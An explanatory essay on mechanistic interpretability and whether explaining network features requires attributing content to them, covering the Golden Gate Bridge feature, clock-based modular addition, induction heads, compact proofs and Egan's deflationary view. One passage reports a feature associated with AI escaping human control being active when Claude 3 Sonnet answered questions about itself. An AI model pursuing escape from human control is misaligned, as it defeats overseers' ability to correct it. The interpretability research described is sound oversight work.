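# Attributing content to the internal features of neural networks: when it is needed and when structural description suffices

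## Features, circuits and what they are said to represent

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for the internal parts of a trained neural network that produce its behaviour, and describe what those parts do. A structural description covers only the parts and the relations between them, for example that one pattern of activity falls when another rises, or that removing a pattern changes the output. A content attribution adds what a part stands for, such as a bridge, a truth value or a goal. Researchers move from structure to content within a single sentence, often harmlessly. It is less clear when a claim about content adds something that a structural description alone could not provide, and what evidence would support such a claim.

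### Activations, directions and the tools for finding them

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the network's state at a token is a long list of numbers, called activations. A list of *n* activations is a point in an *n*-dimensional space, the activation space, where each neuron is one axis. A direction in this space is a particular mixture of neurons, and its activity is how far the network's state extends along it.

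Reading a network neuron by neuron works badly because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Williams (2024), in *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, quotes an example from a 2020 paper on circuits by Chris Olah and colleagues, in which one neuron of an image network responds to cats' eyes and whiskers, to furry legs and to the shiny fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition. A space with many dimensions has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than it has axes, so a network can use more directions than it has neurons, provided that only a few are active at once. Each neuron then contributes to many directions. Superposition is still a hypothesis, and Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that it is unclear whether it is fundamentally valid or merely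 useful in practice.

A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that researchers train to pull these directions apart. It rewrites each activation vector **x** as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here **d**ᵢ is a direction, *f*ᵢ(**x**) is its strength on this input (never below zero), and **b** is a constant. Training penalises the squared error of the reconstruction and the total strength of the active directions, which keeps most of the *f*ᵢ at zero. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to a single-layer language model. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model from Anthropic, with dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million directions. On average, fewer than 300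 of these were active on a token, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations. However, in a test cited by Sharkey and colleagues, replacing GPT-4's activations with the output of a 16-million-entry dictionary reduced performance to that of a model trained with a tenth of the computation.

To build a probe, a researcher picks a property in advance, such as part of speech, and trains a simple classifier to read it from the network's activations. For "The cat meows for dinner", the classifier should output determiner, noun, verb and so on. If it succeeds, the activations contain the information, but the network may not use it. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, report a further concern that a powerful enough probe can memorise the answers while relying little on what the network has learned.

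Researchers find out what a network uses by changing its activity and watching the output. Ablation sets a feature's activity to zero. Steering fixes it at some other value, usually a high one. An interchange intervention runs the network on one input but replaces the activity of one part with the activity that part has on another input. A simpler causal model is a causal abstraction of the network if it correctly predicts the effects of such interventions.

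Intervening on features can reveal effects that their activity alone would not. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The five features whose ablation most reduced the preference for "Sacramento" over "Albany" responded to Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. The Lakers feature was only the 70th most active on the prompt. When the researchers changed the sentence to one about the team's biggest rival, ablating the California and Los Angeles features made little difference. They call the example somewhat cherry-picked. The experiment also did not identify a circuit, which is a set of connected parts that together produce a behaviour, because it ranked features at one layer by their effect on the answer and did not trace how one part acts on the next.

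### Vehicle and content

The literature uses the word "feature" both for parts of a network and for the things those parts respond to. In Olah and colleagues' paper, features are mostly parts of the network, and early layers "contain" them. But the paper also describes neurons that detect "dog related features", such as heads, which are not parts of the network. In a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues, a feature is typically something that a neuron responds to, such as the colour red or a left-facing curve, but the paper also describes features as directions in activation space and counts curve detectors as features.

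Williams, who collected these passages, traces the confusion to a missing distinction, standard in the philosophy of cognitive science, between the vehicle of a representation and its content. The vehicle is the part of a system that does the representing, such as a neuron's firing rate, the printed lines on a map or a direction in a network's activation space. The content is what the vehicle represents, such as a predator, a stretch of territory or a dog's head. The distinction separates two research questions that had looked like one, namely what a network represents (dogs or just fluffy-looking things, for example) and which of its parts do the representing. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) adds that a component is a representation only if its function is to encode information about something outside the system and thereby drive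 appropriate behaviour. Machine-learning papers often use the term more loosely, for any intermediate pattern of activation.

Using "feature" only for the internal item causes the least confusion. Calling a feature a vehicle of content is then a substantive claim, since a feature could have a measurable direction and measurable effects without carrying any content. Sharkey and colleagues note that some researchers call the entries of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary "latents" instead of "features".

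### One feature, described in four steps

The best-known feature that Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet is 34M/31164353, the "Golden Gate Bridge feature". One can describe it while claiming more or less about what it represents.

The most cautious description of the feature gives its place and connections. The feature is one entry in the 34-million-entry dictionary for the network's middle layer, with a definite direction and definite angles to all the others. Features that respond to Alcatraz and the Presidio are close to it, those for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite are further away, and one for the Isle of Skye is further still. Strictly, even these names go beyond structure, which would give only numbers and angles. Such a description is false if the measurements are wrong. Even if they are right, it could fail to describe the network, because the direction is a product of the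 dictionary. This is a real concern, since a single San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary corresponds to two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. There was little to test about the connections, because Anthropic still had to find the circuits in which these features take part, as it conceded in its plain-language summary of the work.

A fuller description includes what activates the feature and what the feature changes. It uses words for things in the world, such as "bridge", but only to sort inputs and outputs. The strongest activations are nearly all on references to the bridge. Pictures of it also activate the feature, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. Strong activity on unrelated text, inactivity on text about the bridge, or steering with no related effect would count against the description. Templeton and colleagues tested much more thoroughly for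 activity on unrelated text than for inactivity on text about the bridge. They had another model, Claude 3 Opus, grade how well about a thousand activations fit the proposed description, and the strong ones fit well. To check for inactivity, they mainly used the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek, and this feature had the highest average activity in every one.

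The steering results are more famous. Claude 3 Sonnet ordinarily denies having a physical form, but with its Golden Gate Bridge feature fixed at ten times the highest observed value, it claimed to be the bridge. Anthropic let the public talk to a steered version for 24 hours. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, this version would recommend spending ten dollars on driving across the bridge and paying the toll. These results are decent evidence for the researchers' description of the feature, because they based that description on what activates the feature and then found matching effects on prompts where it is normally inactive. But ten times the maximum is far outside the network's ordinary range, so the experiment is better evidence of what the feature can do than of what it usually does.

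*Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* argues that the Golden Gate Bridge feature is mostly active on text that has nothing to do with the bridge, and that naming it after its strongest examples gives a false sense of security. Templeton and colleagues had acknowledged in the original paper that weaker activations extend to other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and other monuments, and pointed out that the largest activations have the most impact on behaviour. This answers the complaint as far as behaviour is concerned, but leaves open what the feature represents.

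Saying that the feature represents the Golden Gate Bridge adds a standard of correctness. Suppose the feature becomes mildly active on a passage about Alcatraz. A list of responses would only record this activity. If the content is the bridge, the activity may be a misrepresentation, meaning that the feature represents something that is not so. If the content is closer to "famous sight in San Francisco", the activity is correct. Templeton and colleagues offer several other readings of weak activity: low confidence that the bridge is present, interference from directions that are not quite perpendicular, a flaw in the autoencoder, or a slight error in their own description of the feature. Which activations count as errors depends on the reading, though the activations themselves are the same.

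Evidence can count against attributing a particular content to a feature when another content fits better. For instance, the feature's response to pictures makes it unlikely that it stands for the English words "Golden Gate Bridge". Templeton and colleagues also recall a dispute over Othello-GPT, a network for the board game Othello. Researchers had first looked for features for "black has a piece here" and "white has a piece here", but the network turned out to represent whether a piece belongs to the player to move or to the opponent. How much such evidence can settle depends on what determines content in general. Williams and colleagues describe the problem as explaining what makes a representation stand for cats rather than for dogs or cat-shaped things, and philosophers have no agreed answer.

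The boldest description attributes to the system a belief or desire that it has by means of the feature. Beliefs and desires are propositional attitudes, that is, attitudes to something that can be true or false. Someone might believe that the bridge is large, for example, or want to cross it. The claim must therefore specify both a whole proposition and a particular attitude to it, and the content "Golden Gate Bridge" supplies neither. The claim is false if the supposed belief does not behave like one. The steered model probably did not believe, in any demanding sense, that it was a bridge. It brought the bridge into most of its replies, relevant or not, which suggests that steering forced the topic into its answers. A better test would be whether it drew the consequences of being the bridge, for example that it was made of steel and could not also be in Paris.

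Templeton and colleagues asked the model questions about itself, such as "What is it like to be you?", and set aside the features that also responded to a question about the weather. One of the most active remaining features was associated with AI escaping human control. They warn against inferring from this that the model has malicious goals, since it might use such a feature when explaining that its training made it harmless.

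### Two ways of dividing the field

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, draws nearly the same distinctions in philosophical terms. He describes algorithmic interpretability as the study of the procedures a network carries out, with circuits as the leading case. Representational interpretability is the study of what the network's internal states represent, and it excludes patterns of activity that represent nothing. He divides it into conceptual interpretability, the study of concepts such as *Golden Gate Bridge*, and propositional interpretability, the study of attitudes such as believing that the Golden Gate Bridge is large. He regards the propositional kind as indispensable for understanding AI systems.

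The bridge feature's location and connections then belong to algorithmic work, "it represents the bridge" is a conceptual claim, and "the model believes that it is the bridge" is a propositional one. The record of what activates the feature and what the feature changes does not clearly fit any of these categories, which is awkward because most of the evidence about the feature is of this kind.

Davies and Khakzar divide the field into semantic interpretation, which studies what representations a network learns and uses, and algorithmic interpretation, which studies what operations it performs over them. They borrow David Marr's distinction between the goal of an information-processing system, its representations and algorithms, and their physical implementation, and they place both kinds of work at the second level. Their division resembles Chalmers's, but the standards for representation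 differ. Davies and Khakzar count probing as semantic interpretation, and they describe its strong assumption as the claim that a network represents a property if and only if a probe can consistently predict that property from the activations. By that test a reliable correlation is enough for representation, whereas Chalmers requires the internal state to stand for something.

The second difference, between describing how features interact and saying what they represent, matters more. A researcher can label features with numbers instead of names and still write down which ones excite or suppress which others, and predict the result of an intervention. This casts doubt on the idea that, if algorithms are operations over representations, nobody can fully state the algorithm without saying what the representations are of.

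Three views differ on whether explaining a network requires saying what its parts represent. The first holds that it doesn't, once researchers know how the parts affect one another and what interventions do. The second holds that content is a useful gloss on structure. On this view, the structure provides the explanation, and a name like "the bridge feature" helps people follow and apply it. The third and most demanding view holds that content is part of the explanation, because one cannot say why a network succeeds at a task, or what kind of mistake it makes when it fails, without saying what its parts represent.

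## The view that structural description is enough

People who think structural description is enough claim that researchers can find a mechanism, describe it and test it without saying what its parts stand for, and that adding this interpretation afterwards would not improve any prediction. Someone who holds this view can still accept that features have content. The best evidence for it comes from small networks trained on artificial tasks, because researchers have come closest to complete accounts of those networks.

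### Addition on a clock

Addition modulo 12 works like a clock face, where 7 + 8 gives 3 because the count starts again after 12. One can also do the sum by adding angles. If each number *n* has the angle 30*n* degrees, 7 is at 210 degrees and 8 is at 240. Together they make 450 degrees, a full turn plus 90, and 90 degrees is the position of 3.

A network can do this with the cosine and sine of each angle, using two standard identities:

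$$\cos(210^\circ+240^\circ)=\cos 210^\circ\cos 240^\circ-\sin 210^\circ\sin 240^\circ=0.43-0.43=0$$

$$\sin(210^\circ+240^\circ)=\sin 210^\circ\cos 240^\circ+\cos 210^\circ\sin 240^\circ=0.25+0.75=1$$

A cosine of 0 and a sine of 1 put the point at 90 degrees. To choose an answer, the network gives each candidate *c* the score cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)), where *w* is 30 degrees. The score is 1 at *c* = 3, 0.87 at 2 and 4, and −1 at 9, on the opposite side of the clock.

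The wrong answers 2 and 4 score almost as high as the right answer, 3, and a larger modulus makes the gap even smaller. Adding a second circle with a different step widens it. If each number takes a step of 150 degrees, 7 lands at 330 degrees and 8 at 120. Their sum is again 90 degrees, which is also where 3 lands. The right answer therefore scores 1 on this circle too, but 2 and 4 score −0.87. When the scores from both circles are added, 3 gets 2 and its neighbours get 0. The highest-scoring wrong answers are now 1 and 5, with a total of 1 each.

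*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reports finding this method in a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) with one layer, trained on addition modulo 113. Each number enters the network as a list of 113 digits, all zero except a one in that number's slot. The first weight matrix turns this list into cosines and sines, mainly at five frequencies, with steps of 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times 360/113 degrees. The middle of the network forms the products in the identities, and the last matrices compute the scores and add them up over the five circles.

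Nanda and colleagues found that five cosine waves accounted for 95 per cent of the variance in the network's output scores. When they deleted any one of the five frequencies from the scores, the loss (the measure of error that training minimises) rose sharply. Deleting everything except the five reduced the already tiny loss by 70 per cent. Removing the ten matching directions, a cosine and a sine for each frequency, from the neurons' activity made the network perform worse than guessing.

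The mechanism also helped to explain grokking, in which a network succeeds on unseen examples long after it has learned its training examples. This network was trained on only 30 per cent of the possible sums and soon got these right, but it failed on the rest until about 10,000 passes through the data. By tracking the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues found that the general method had formed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes. They could not have seen this from accuracy alone, because the network's performance on unseen sums did not improve during that period.

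Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, later applied the same kind of analysis to other operations, such as combining two ways of shuffling a set of objects, with matrices taking the place of rotations. But *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that changing the training settings can produce a qualitatively different mechanism for the same sums. The number of frequencies also varies with the network's design. One-layer networks without attention use about half as many frequencies as there are numbers, and one-layer transformers use far fewer. Networks therefore add in more than one way, though each explanation so far is structural.

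### New names for the same tokens

The clock account does not depend on the tokens being numbers. They could be hours, with the network computing that eight hours after seven o'clock it is three o'clock, or twelve arbitrary symbols, with a table that gives the symbol to produce for each pair. The weights, angles and ablation results would be the same. The inputs do not even have to be entries in a list. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that an image-generating network trained on pictures of the operands also adds using periodic features and trigonometric identities.

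Renaming can even turn one operation into another. Earlier studies of modular multiplication had found activity at nearly all frequencies, and the method looked different from the one for addition and harder to interpret. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces this to the order in which researchers had placed the numbers. Modulo 13, for instance, every number from 1 to 12 is a power of 2: 11 is 2⁷, 9 is 2⁸ and 8 is 2³. Multiplying the numbers therefore amounts to adding their exponents modulo 12. When the researchers ordered the tokens by exponent, only a few frequencies remained, as in addition. The same network can thus be described as adding 7 and 8 to get 3 or as multiplying 11 by 9 to get 8, depending on how its tokens are named.

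On the structural view, no prediction depends on whether such a network represents numbers or exponents. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the addition algorithm as representing numbers as rotations, but "assigns a rotation to each token" would do equally well. The philosopher Frances Egan would still attribute mathematical contents, such as angles, to the network's parts, but those contents give no reason to say that the network represents numbers rather than hours.

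### Copying without meaning

The clock mechanism comes from networks that only do addition, but induction heads, which Olsson and colleagues described in 2022, occur in language models trained on ordinary text. An attention head is a part of a transformer that, at each token, draws in activity from selected earlier tokens. Suppose a text contains A B C D and later repeats A B C. A previous-token head has already added a trace of each token to the position after it, so the position of D carries a trace of C. At the second C, the induction head gives most weight to positions that carry a trace of C. It therefore draws in activity from D's position and raises D's score as the next token.

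The rule is to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. It is defined only in terms of positions and matches, and it applies to random strings of tokens as well as to sentences.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied copying with sequences that had no meaning as a whole. Each had five random words, a target word, ten distractors and then the first five words again, after which the model should produce the target. They sorted the words into four bands by their frequency in the training text and added a mixed condition. They found circuits with an algorithm that removes a connection if replacing its activity with activity from a disrupted sequence barely changes the output. Three runs per condition in each of five language models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, produced 75 circuits.

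The circuits differed from one another, and in the four larger models those for rare words had more connections than those for common words. This is weak evidence that the models copy rare words by separate means, because connections that the algorithm had found for only one band helped on the other bands 81 to 97 per cent as much as on that band. In the four larger models, the connections common to at least three of the five conditions were enough for about 99 per cent of the full circuits' accuracy. Repeated runs on the same band also produced different circuits. In the largest model, only 21 to 27 per cent of connections appeared in all three runs, yet the resulting circuits worked equally well. One difference that did hold up was that the models' predictions settled at later layers for rare words.

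Makou and colleagues also ran interchange interventions, moving the activity at the final position from a sequence in one band to a sequence in another. In the four larger models, the output followed the transplanted activity at least 94 per cent of the time. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the swap worked best in layers near the end of the network, where the activity may already amount to the answer. The tests on other bands are more convincing.

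On the whole, the study supports the structural view, because the common mechanism is a rule about matches and the researchers tested it without asking what any word meant. But the study also shows that a list of connections, about as structural as a description can be, may be a poor guide to the mechanism. Defenders of the structural view therefore need a coarser description, and it is a separate question whether structure alone can determine which one.

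### From a mechanism to a guarantee

If a mechanism is real, knowing it should save work. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested whether knowing a network's mechanism shortens a proof of its accuracy. They trained 151 small networks, each with a single attention head, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The networks' average accuracy was 0.9992. In these networks, the head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one below it, almost regardless of which number comes last, and then raises the score of whatever it attends to.

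A proof here is a program that computes a figure from the network's weights, together with a mathematical argument that this figure never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. The simplest program runs the network on all 64⁴ inputs, about 16.8 million. The cubic proof relies on the network's separate paths and on the fact that the order of the numbers hardly matters. If the network is right on certain sequences with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the sequences that mix them. The sub-cubic proof also uses the fact that attention to a number grows with its size and barely depends on the last number in the sequence, so it can treat many cases together.

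| Proof | Operations (approximate) | Guaranteed accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 0.999 |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 0.953 |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 0.702 |

The cubic proof is a very good trade-off, since it takes about four million times less computation than brute force and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points. The sub-cubic guarantee is poor for a network that is almost always right, because a proof has to assume the worst about everything the explanation leaves out. This requirement also makes the method useful for grading explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs this way, as a check that takes the weights and an explanation and returns a guarantee. Gross and colleagues found that the guarantee tended to be higher for the same amount of computation when their simplified picture of attention fitted a network better.

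The main direction in the attention pattern is called the "size direction". But the proofs require only a ranking of the 64 tokens, so they would hold for any 64 symbols with a fixed ranking.

The method has so far worked on toy networks, and Gross and colleagues identify a serious obstacle to extending it. Their networks multiply several matrices together, and simplifying each matrix introduces a small error. When they assumed that these errors combined in the worst possible way, the total was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that why such errors don't build up often has no short explanation. They suggest settling for claims about what typically happens instead of guarantees.

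The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that funded their project, has been working on estimates of this kind. Christiano, Neyman and Xu set out the idea in *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022). They treat two quantities as independent unless they know of a reason for them to be correlated, and revise the estimate if they find one. A hundred errors of size one could add up to 100, but if they are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, their total is typically around 10. An explanation of a network would then be a formal record of the correlations that matter, which a program would use to make estimates.

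This record need not be readable by humans and could be as long as the network's list of weights. The Center wants to use it to estimate the chance of failures too rare to turn up in testing, and to flag familiar outputs produced in unfamiliar ways. The 2022 paper poses the problem of building such an estimator but does not solve it, so this is much weaker evidence than the proofs. The programme does show that one can coherently ask for an explanation without labels. The parts may still have content, since on most philosophical theories a state's content does not depend on whether anybody reads it.

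### Taking the weights apart

In all the experiments described so far, researchers picked a task and then looked for the mechanism behind it. Parameter decomposition starts instead from the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) argues that if training writes mechanisms into the weights, the weights are a natural place to look for them. It also describes two earlier versions of the method. One split a network into components that sum to the original and allowed only a few to be active on each input. The other reduced the computation by using simpler components and training a function to predict which ones are needed for each input.

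Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied a third version to a whole language model, though a small one with four layers and 67 million parameters. They write each weight matrix *W* as a sum of simple pieces and a small remainder:

$$W=\sum_c \mathbf{u}_c\mathbf{v}_c^{\top}+\Delta$$

A piece responds to incoming activity along the direction **v** and adds outgoing activity along the direction **u**. For every token, a second network gives each piece an importance *g* between 0 and 1. The researchers then multiply each piece by a factor between *g* and 1, so a piece with importance 1 keeps its full strength, while a piece with importance 0 can have any strength from zero to full. Training pushes the importances down but requires the output to stay nearly the same, even when an adversarial search chooses the factors that do the most damage. Switching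 off all the unimportant pieces together is not enough, because two of them might cancel each other out, in which case removing both would be harmless but removing only one would not.

About 10,000 pieces ended up in use, with an average of 205 important at each token. Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available pieces from half to four times the original to check whether pieces would split when more were available, as Anthropic's San Francisco feature had. By a slightly different count, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. With transcoders, which are close relatives of sparse autoencoders, the number in use grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dictionary.

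One pair of pieces in an attention layer is active on nearly every token. The interaction between them is strong for tokens just before the current one and weak or negative for distant tokens, and removing it destroys attention to the recent past in several heads. This is a clear example of a mechanism described in terms of position alone. Other pieces have descriptions such as "activates on coordinating conjunctions", which only classify the inputs.

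The decomposition is still far from perfect. With only the important pieces switched on, the model predicts text about as well as the original did after 12 per cent of its training. Its output stays reasonably close to the original's when the adversarial search runs for 20 steps, but not when it runs for 160. Bushnaq and colleagues may be right that complete robustness would not be desirable, but the pieces are still better described as candidates for the network's mechanisms.

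Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, object that a weight matrix usually allows many decompositions and that one cannot tell from the weights alone which of them the network uses. In their method, each piece switches on together with one feature of the network's activations, and the pieces of a matrix must reproduce its output. They tested the method on single matrices from larger models, including one with eight billion parameters. In a two-billion-parameter model, a language model acting as judge was given five text examples, four of which activated the same piece, and had to pick the odd one out. It succeeded 62 per cent of the time for their pieces and 20 per cent of the time, which is chance, for pieces found by Bushnaq and colleagues' method. The comparison is a little unfair to the older method, which its inventors had used to decompose a whole network.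 Cao and colleagues describe their pieces as "grounded", but the pieces are grounded in other internal items. Their method adds more structure without connecting the pieces to anything outside the network.

Researchers do rely on meaning when they use a judge of this sort, because the judge has to notice what the texts have in common. But the judge measures how easily people could describe the pieces, and a piece could fail that test and still do exactly what the decomposition implies.

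### What "Tuesday" adds

Engels and colleagues reported in 2024 that some language models' activations for the seven days of the week lie on a circle. Their interventions indicated that models use such circles to answer questions like which day comes two days after Monday. The structure resembles the earlier clock, but with seven points about 51 degrees apart. Tuesday is the third point, counting from Sunday. Someone who thinks structural description is enough could argue that the name "Tuesday" adds nothing to this description.

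Calling a point on the circle "Tuesday" adds nothing to the account of the arithmetic. Even "third" is more than the arithmetic needs, because one could move every name one place round the circle and "two days later" would still mean two steps. The point's connections to the rest of the model distinguish it from the other points. The token "Tuesday" moves activity there, as "mardi" and "martes" presumably do, and activity there raises the score of "Wednesday" after the words "tomorrow is". A defender of structure can list all these connections and treat "Tuesday" as a short name for the list. The name is still useful, since anyone who knows about Tuesdays can guess at connections nobody has measured, perhaps to American elections. Researchers can then test each guess as a prediction about activity.

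Mistakes are harder for the structural view to handle. Suppose a model processes the date 6 October 2026, which is a Tuesday, its activity moves to the fourth point, and it answers "Wednesday". A structural account can describe each step and the mismatch between the answer and the calendar. But saying that the internal state was itself wrong about the date requires taking the fourth point to stand for Wednesday, which is a content attribution. A defender of the structural view can reply that nobody needs this attribution to repair the model. An engineer could compare the activity on this date with the activity on dates the model gets right, find where the two diverge and change the weights there. This is a good but partial answer, because the engineer relies on a list of correct dates, and somebody has to say what makes that list the right standard.

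### Does the choice of task bring meaning back in?

The same worry applies to the artificial tasks. Researchers decided that the networks should add, copy or find the largest number, and judged the outputs by that standard. Even building meaningless sequences takes some knowledge of meaning. The multiplication case may be the most awkward for the structural view. Researchers who put the tokens in the order of addition saw a confusing mix of frequencies, and the pattern appeared only when somebody reordered the tokens using the arithmetic of multiplication. Much of the explanation seems to depend on knowing what the tokens stood for.

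The best reply is that knowing what the tokens stood for helped researchers find the mechanism but isn't part of it. Addition modulo 12 is a table with 144 entries, which can be written in meaningless symbols, and "correct" means agreeing with the table. The order that makes multiplication look simple is also a fact about its table, and somebody who had never heard of multiplication could in principle find it by trying different orders until few frequencies remained. The objection applies even less to parameter decomposition, which needs no table of right answers because it uses the network's own original output for comparison.

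I think this reply works for every artificial task described here, but it requires that someone can write the standard down. Gross and colleagues acknowledge this requirement for their proofs, which can cover any aspect of performance that has a formal specification. Nobody has a table of honest answers for a chatbot, so a person sorting its answers into honest and dishonest ones has to understand what they say and judge what information the system had. The description of the behaviour to be explained therefore has to refer to meaning. Critics of the structural view need a separate argument to show that the description of the parts that produce the behaviour must also refer to meaning.

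## The view that content is a useful gloss

In Frances Egan's account of the mind, structure provides the whole explanation, and content is a gloss, a description that people add to connect the structure with the questions they started from. This account is consistent with how an engineer can repair a model that gets dates wrong. The engineer doesn't need to say that the model's internal state stood for the wrong day, but somebody has to supply the list of correct dates.

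Egan makes three claims in her Brains Blog precis of her 2025 book, *Deflating Mental Representation*. First, calling a state a representation does not presuppose a special relation between the state and what it is about, such as a coffee cup or Paris. Second, the same kind of state could have had a different content, or none. Third, people always attribute content for some purpose.

Egan takes vehicles, by contrast, to be entirely real, and in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation* she compares them with genes. Molecular biologists group chemical structures by their power to produce proteins and ignore much of their other chemistry. Neuroscientists likewise group neural states by what they do in seeing or reaching. The states would do these things whatever anyone called them, so Egan does not regard representations as a convenient fiction.

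### An adding machine

Egan's simplest example is a machine that adds. Describing it takes two mappings. One groups the machine's physical states into types, for instance all the voltages that count as the same symbol, and these types are the vehicles. The other, *I*, gives each vehicle a number. The machine adds if, whenever the vehicles *s*₁ and *s*₂ cause it to go into *s*₃, the numbers satisfy

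$$I(s_3)=I(s_1)+I(s_2)$$

If *s*₁ has the number 2 and *s*₂ has the number 3, the machine must go into the state whose number is 5. Egan calls these numbers mathematical contents. They are useful because "it adds" then describes every transition the machine makes.

Her more realistic examples work the same way. In a theory of reaching by Shadmehr and Wise, the brain works out the positions of the hand and the target, subtracts one from the other, and turns the difference into changes of joint angle. A sailor who knows the way from his home port to his ship, and from the port to a buried treasure, can find his course by the same subtraction. In David Marr's theory of vision, an early filter takes in light intensities and calculates how fast they change across the image. Egan (2013), in *How to think about mental content*, calls such descriptions "environment neutral" because the filter would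 compute the same function in a world where light behaved differently, or as part of a system for hearing.

For the same reason, the function cannot explain on its own why the filter helps anyone to see. According to Egan, a complete theory also specifies the algorithm, the structures it operates on, and how neural matter realises them. It also includes what she calls the ecological component, which is a set of general facts about the organism's normal environment, including reliable correlations between internal structures and things outside. In our surroundings, light intensity tends to change sharply at the edges of objects, so a system that finds sharp changes will usually find edges. The theory can include all this without saying that any internal state represents an edge.

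### Flies, food and small dark moving things

People still say that a structure represents an edge, and Egan thinks they have good reasons. This description lets them sort the structure's activity into accurate responses, caused by an edge, and mistakes, caused by something else. The gloss also links the mathematics to the ability the theory was meant to explain, which is seeing where things are. It helps researchers keep track of what happens inside the system. Early in a project, when there is hardly any theory to gloss, a content attribution can stand in for a mechanism that nobody has found yet.

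Egan's favourite example of how purpose selects content is the frog that snaps at flies. The internal state that triggers its tongue correlates with flies, with frog food and with small dark moving things. Philosophers who derive content from biological function have defended each of these as what the state represents. Egan expects the choice to depend on what the theorist wants to explain. "Fly" suits an account of the frog's place in its environment, "food" an account of how the process keeps the frog alive, and "small dark moving thing" an account of how its prey-catching mechanism works.

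The choice of content determines what counts as a mistake, even though the frog's behaviour and neurons are the same on every reading. Snapping at an edible beetle is an error if the content is "fly" but not if it is "food". Snapping at a pellet is an error on both of those readings, but not if the content is "small dark moving thing".

On this view, the facts about a system limit which contents theorists can attribute to it, and theorists choose among those contents to suit their purpose. Egan says, for example, that interpreting a system's states as share prices would be justified only if the states followed the market, which would require a causal connection or an extraordinary coincidence.

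In *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, a review of the book, Orlandi (2026) objects that our inability to say exactly what an animal's neurons represent does not show that they represent nothing, or that what they represent depends on our interests. This is correct, and the frog example alone does not refute the idea that content is a real relation. But it does challenge that idea, because if all three contents fit the causal facts, anyone who thinks that one of them is the true content has to explain what makes it so, and preferably why it matters to the frog.

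### The bridge feature again

Egan writes about brains and simple machines, so the application to language models that follows is an extension of her account. She comes closest to it in a remark about artificial neural networks in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*. A model of this kind posits representations, she writes, if it treats patterns of activity in the hidden units as causes of some ability and assigns them contents in a gloss. *Explaining Representation*, her earlier reply to the philosopher Mohan Matthen, instead lists such networks among the systems that have no structures "naturally interpretable as representations". The later remark fits current research better, because researchers now use sparse autoencoders and interventions to look for patterns of this kind in hidden units.

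On this view, "Golden Gate Bridge" is a gloss on a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature's mathematical content is a number, the strength of one direction in the middle layer. Its physical realisation is easier to describe than a brain's, since engineers know how chips store and multiply activations. The ecological component would consist of facts about the text and pictures that the network normally receives. The feature is strongly active almost only on references to the bridge, and a passage that mentions the bridge is likely to go on to mention San Francisco. These facts would help explain why such a feature is useful for predicting the next word.

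When Anthropic published the feature, the algorithm was the missing part, because nobody had traced the circuits the feature belongs to. In Egan's terms, the label was more a placeholder for a future theory than a gloss. By contrast, the theory of the network that adds on a clock is nearly complete, and glossing its tokens as numbers or as hours is optional.

The best label for the bridge feature can depend on the researcher's purpose, much as it does for the frog. "Golden Gate Bridge" is a good label for explaining why the steered model claimed to be the bridge. Someone studying how the network groups places might prefer "famous sight in San Francisco". On Egan's account, once researchers know what activates the feature and what the feature changes, there is no further fact about which label is right, so there is also no fact about whether its mild activity on Alcatraz is a mistake.

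A language model's normal environment is harder to identify than the frog's, which is roughly the kind of pond where its ancestors lived. The model's environment could be its training text or its conversations with users, and these may differ a good deal. An ecological component for a feature therefore has to specify the inputs it covers.

### Finding the vehicles in the first place

Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, object that realism about vehicles is hard to combine with purpose-dependent content. Neuroscientists identify vehicles by looking for signals that correlate with something, such as a cue or a movement, and provisionally taking a signal to represent it. They then revise the signal, its content and its supposed function together, and may end up with a different vehicle, such as the timing of spikes instead of their rate, or a population of cells instead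 of a single cell. Mace and Roskies argue that if scientists need content to identify vehicles, Egan cannot include vehicles in the theory and leave content out. They suspect that her view will collapse into realism about both or pragmatism about both.

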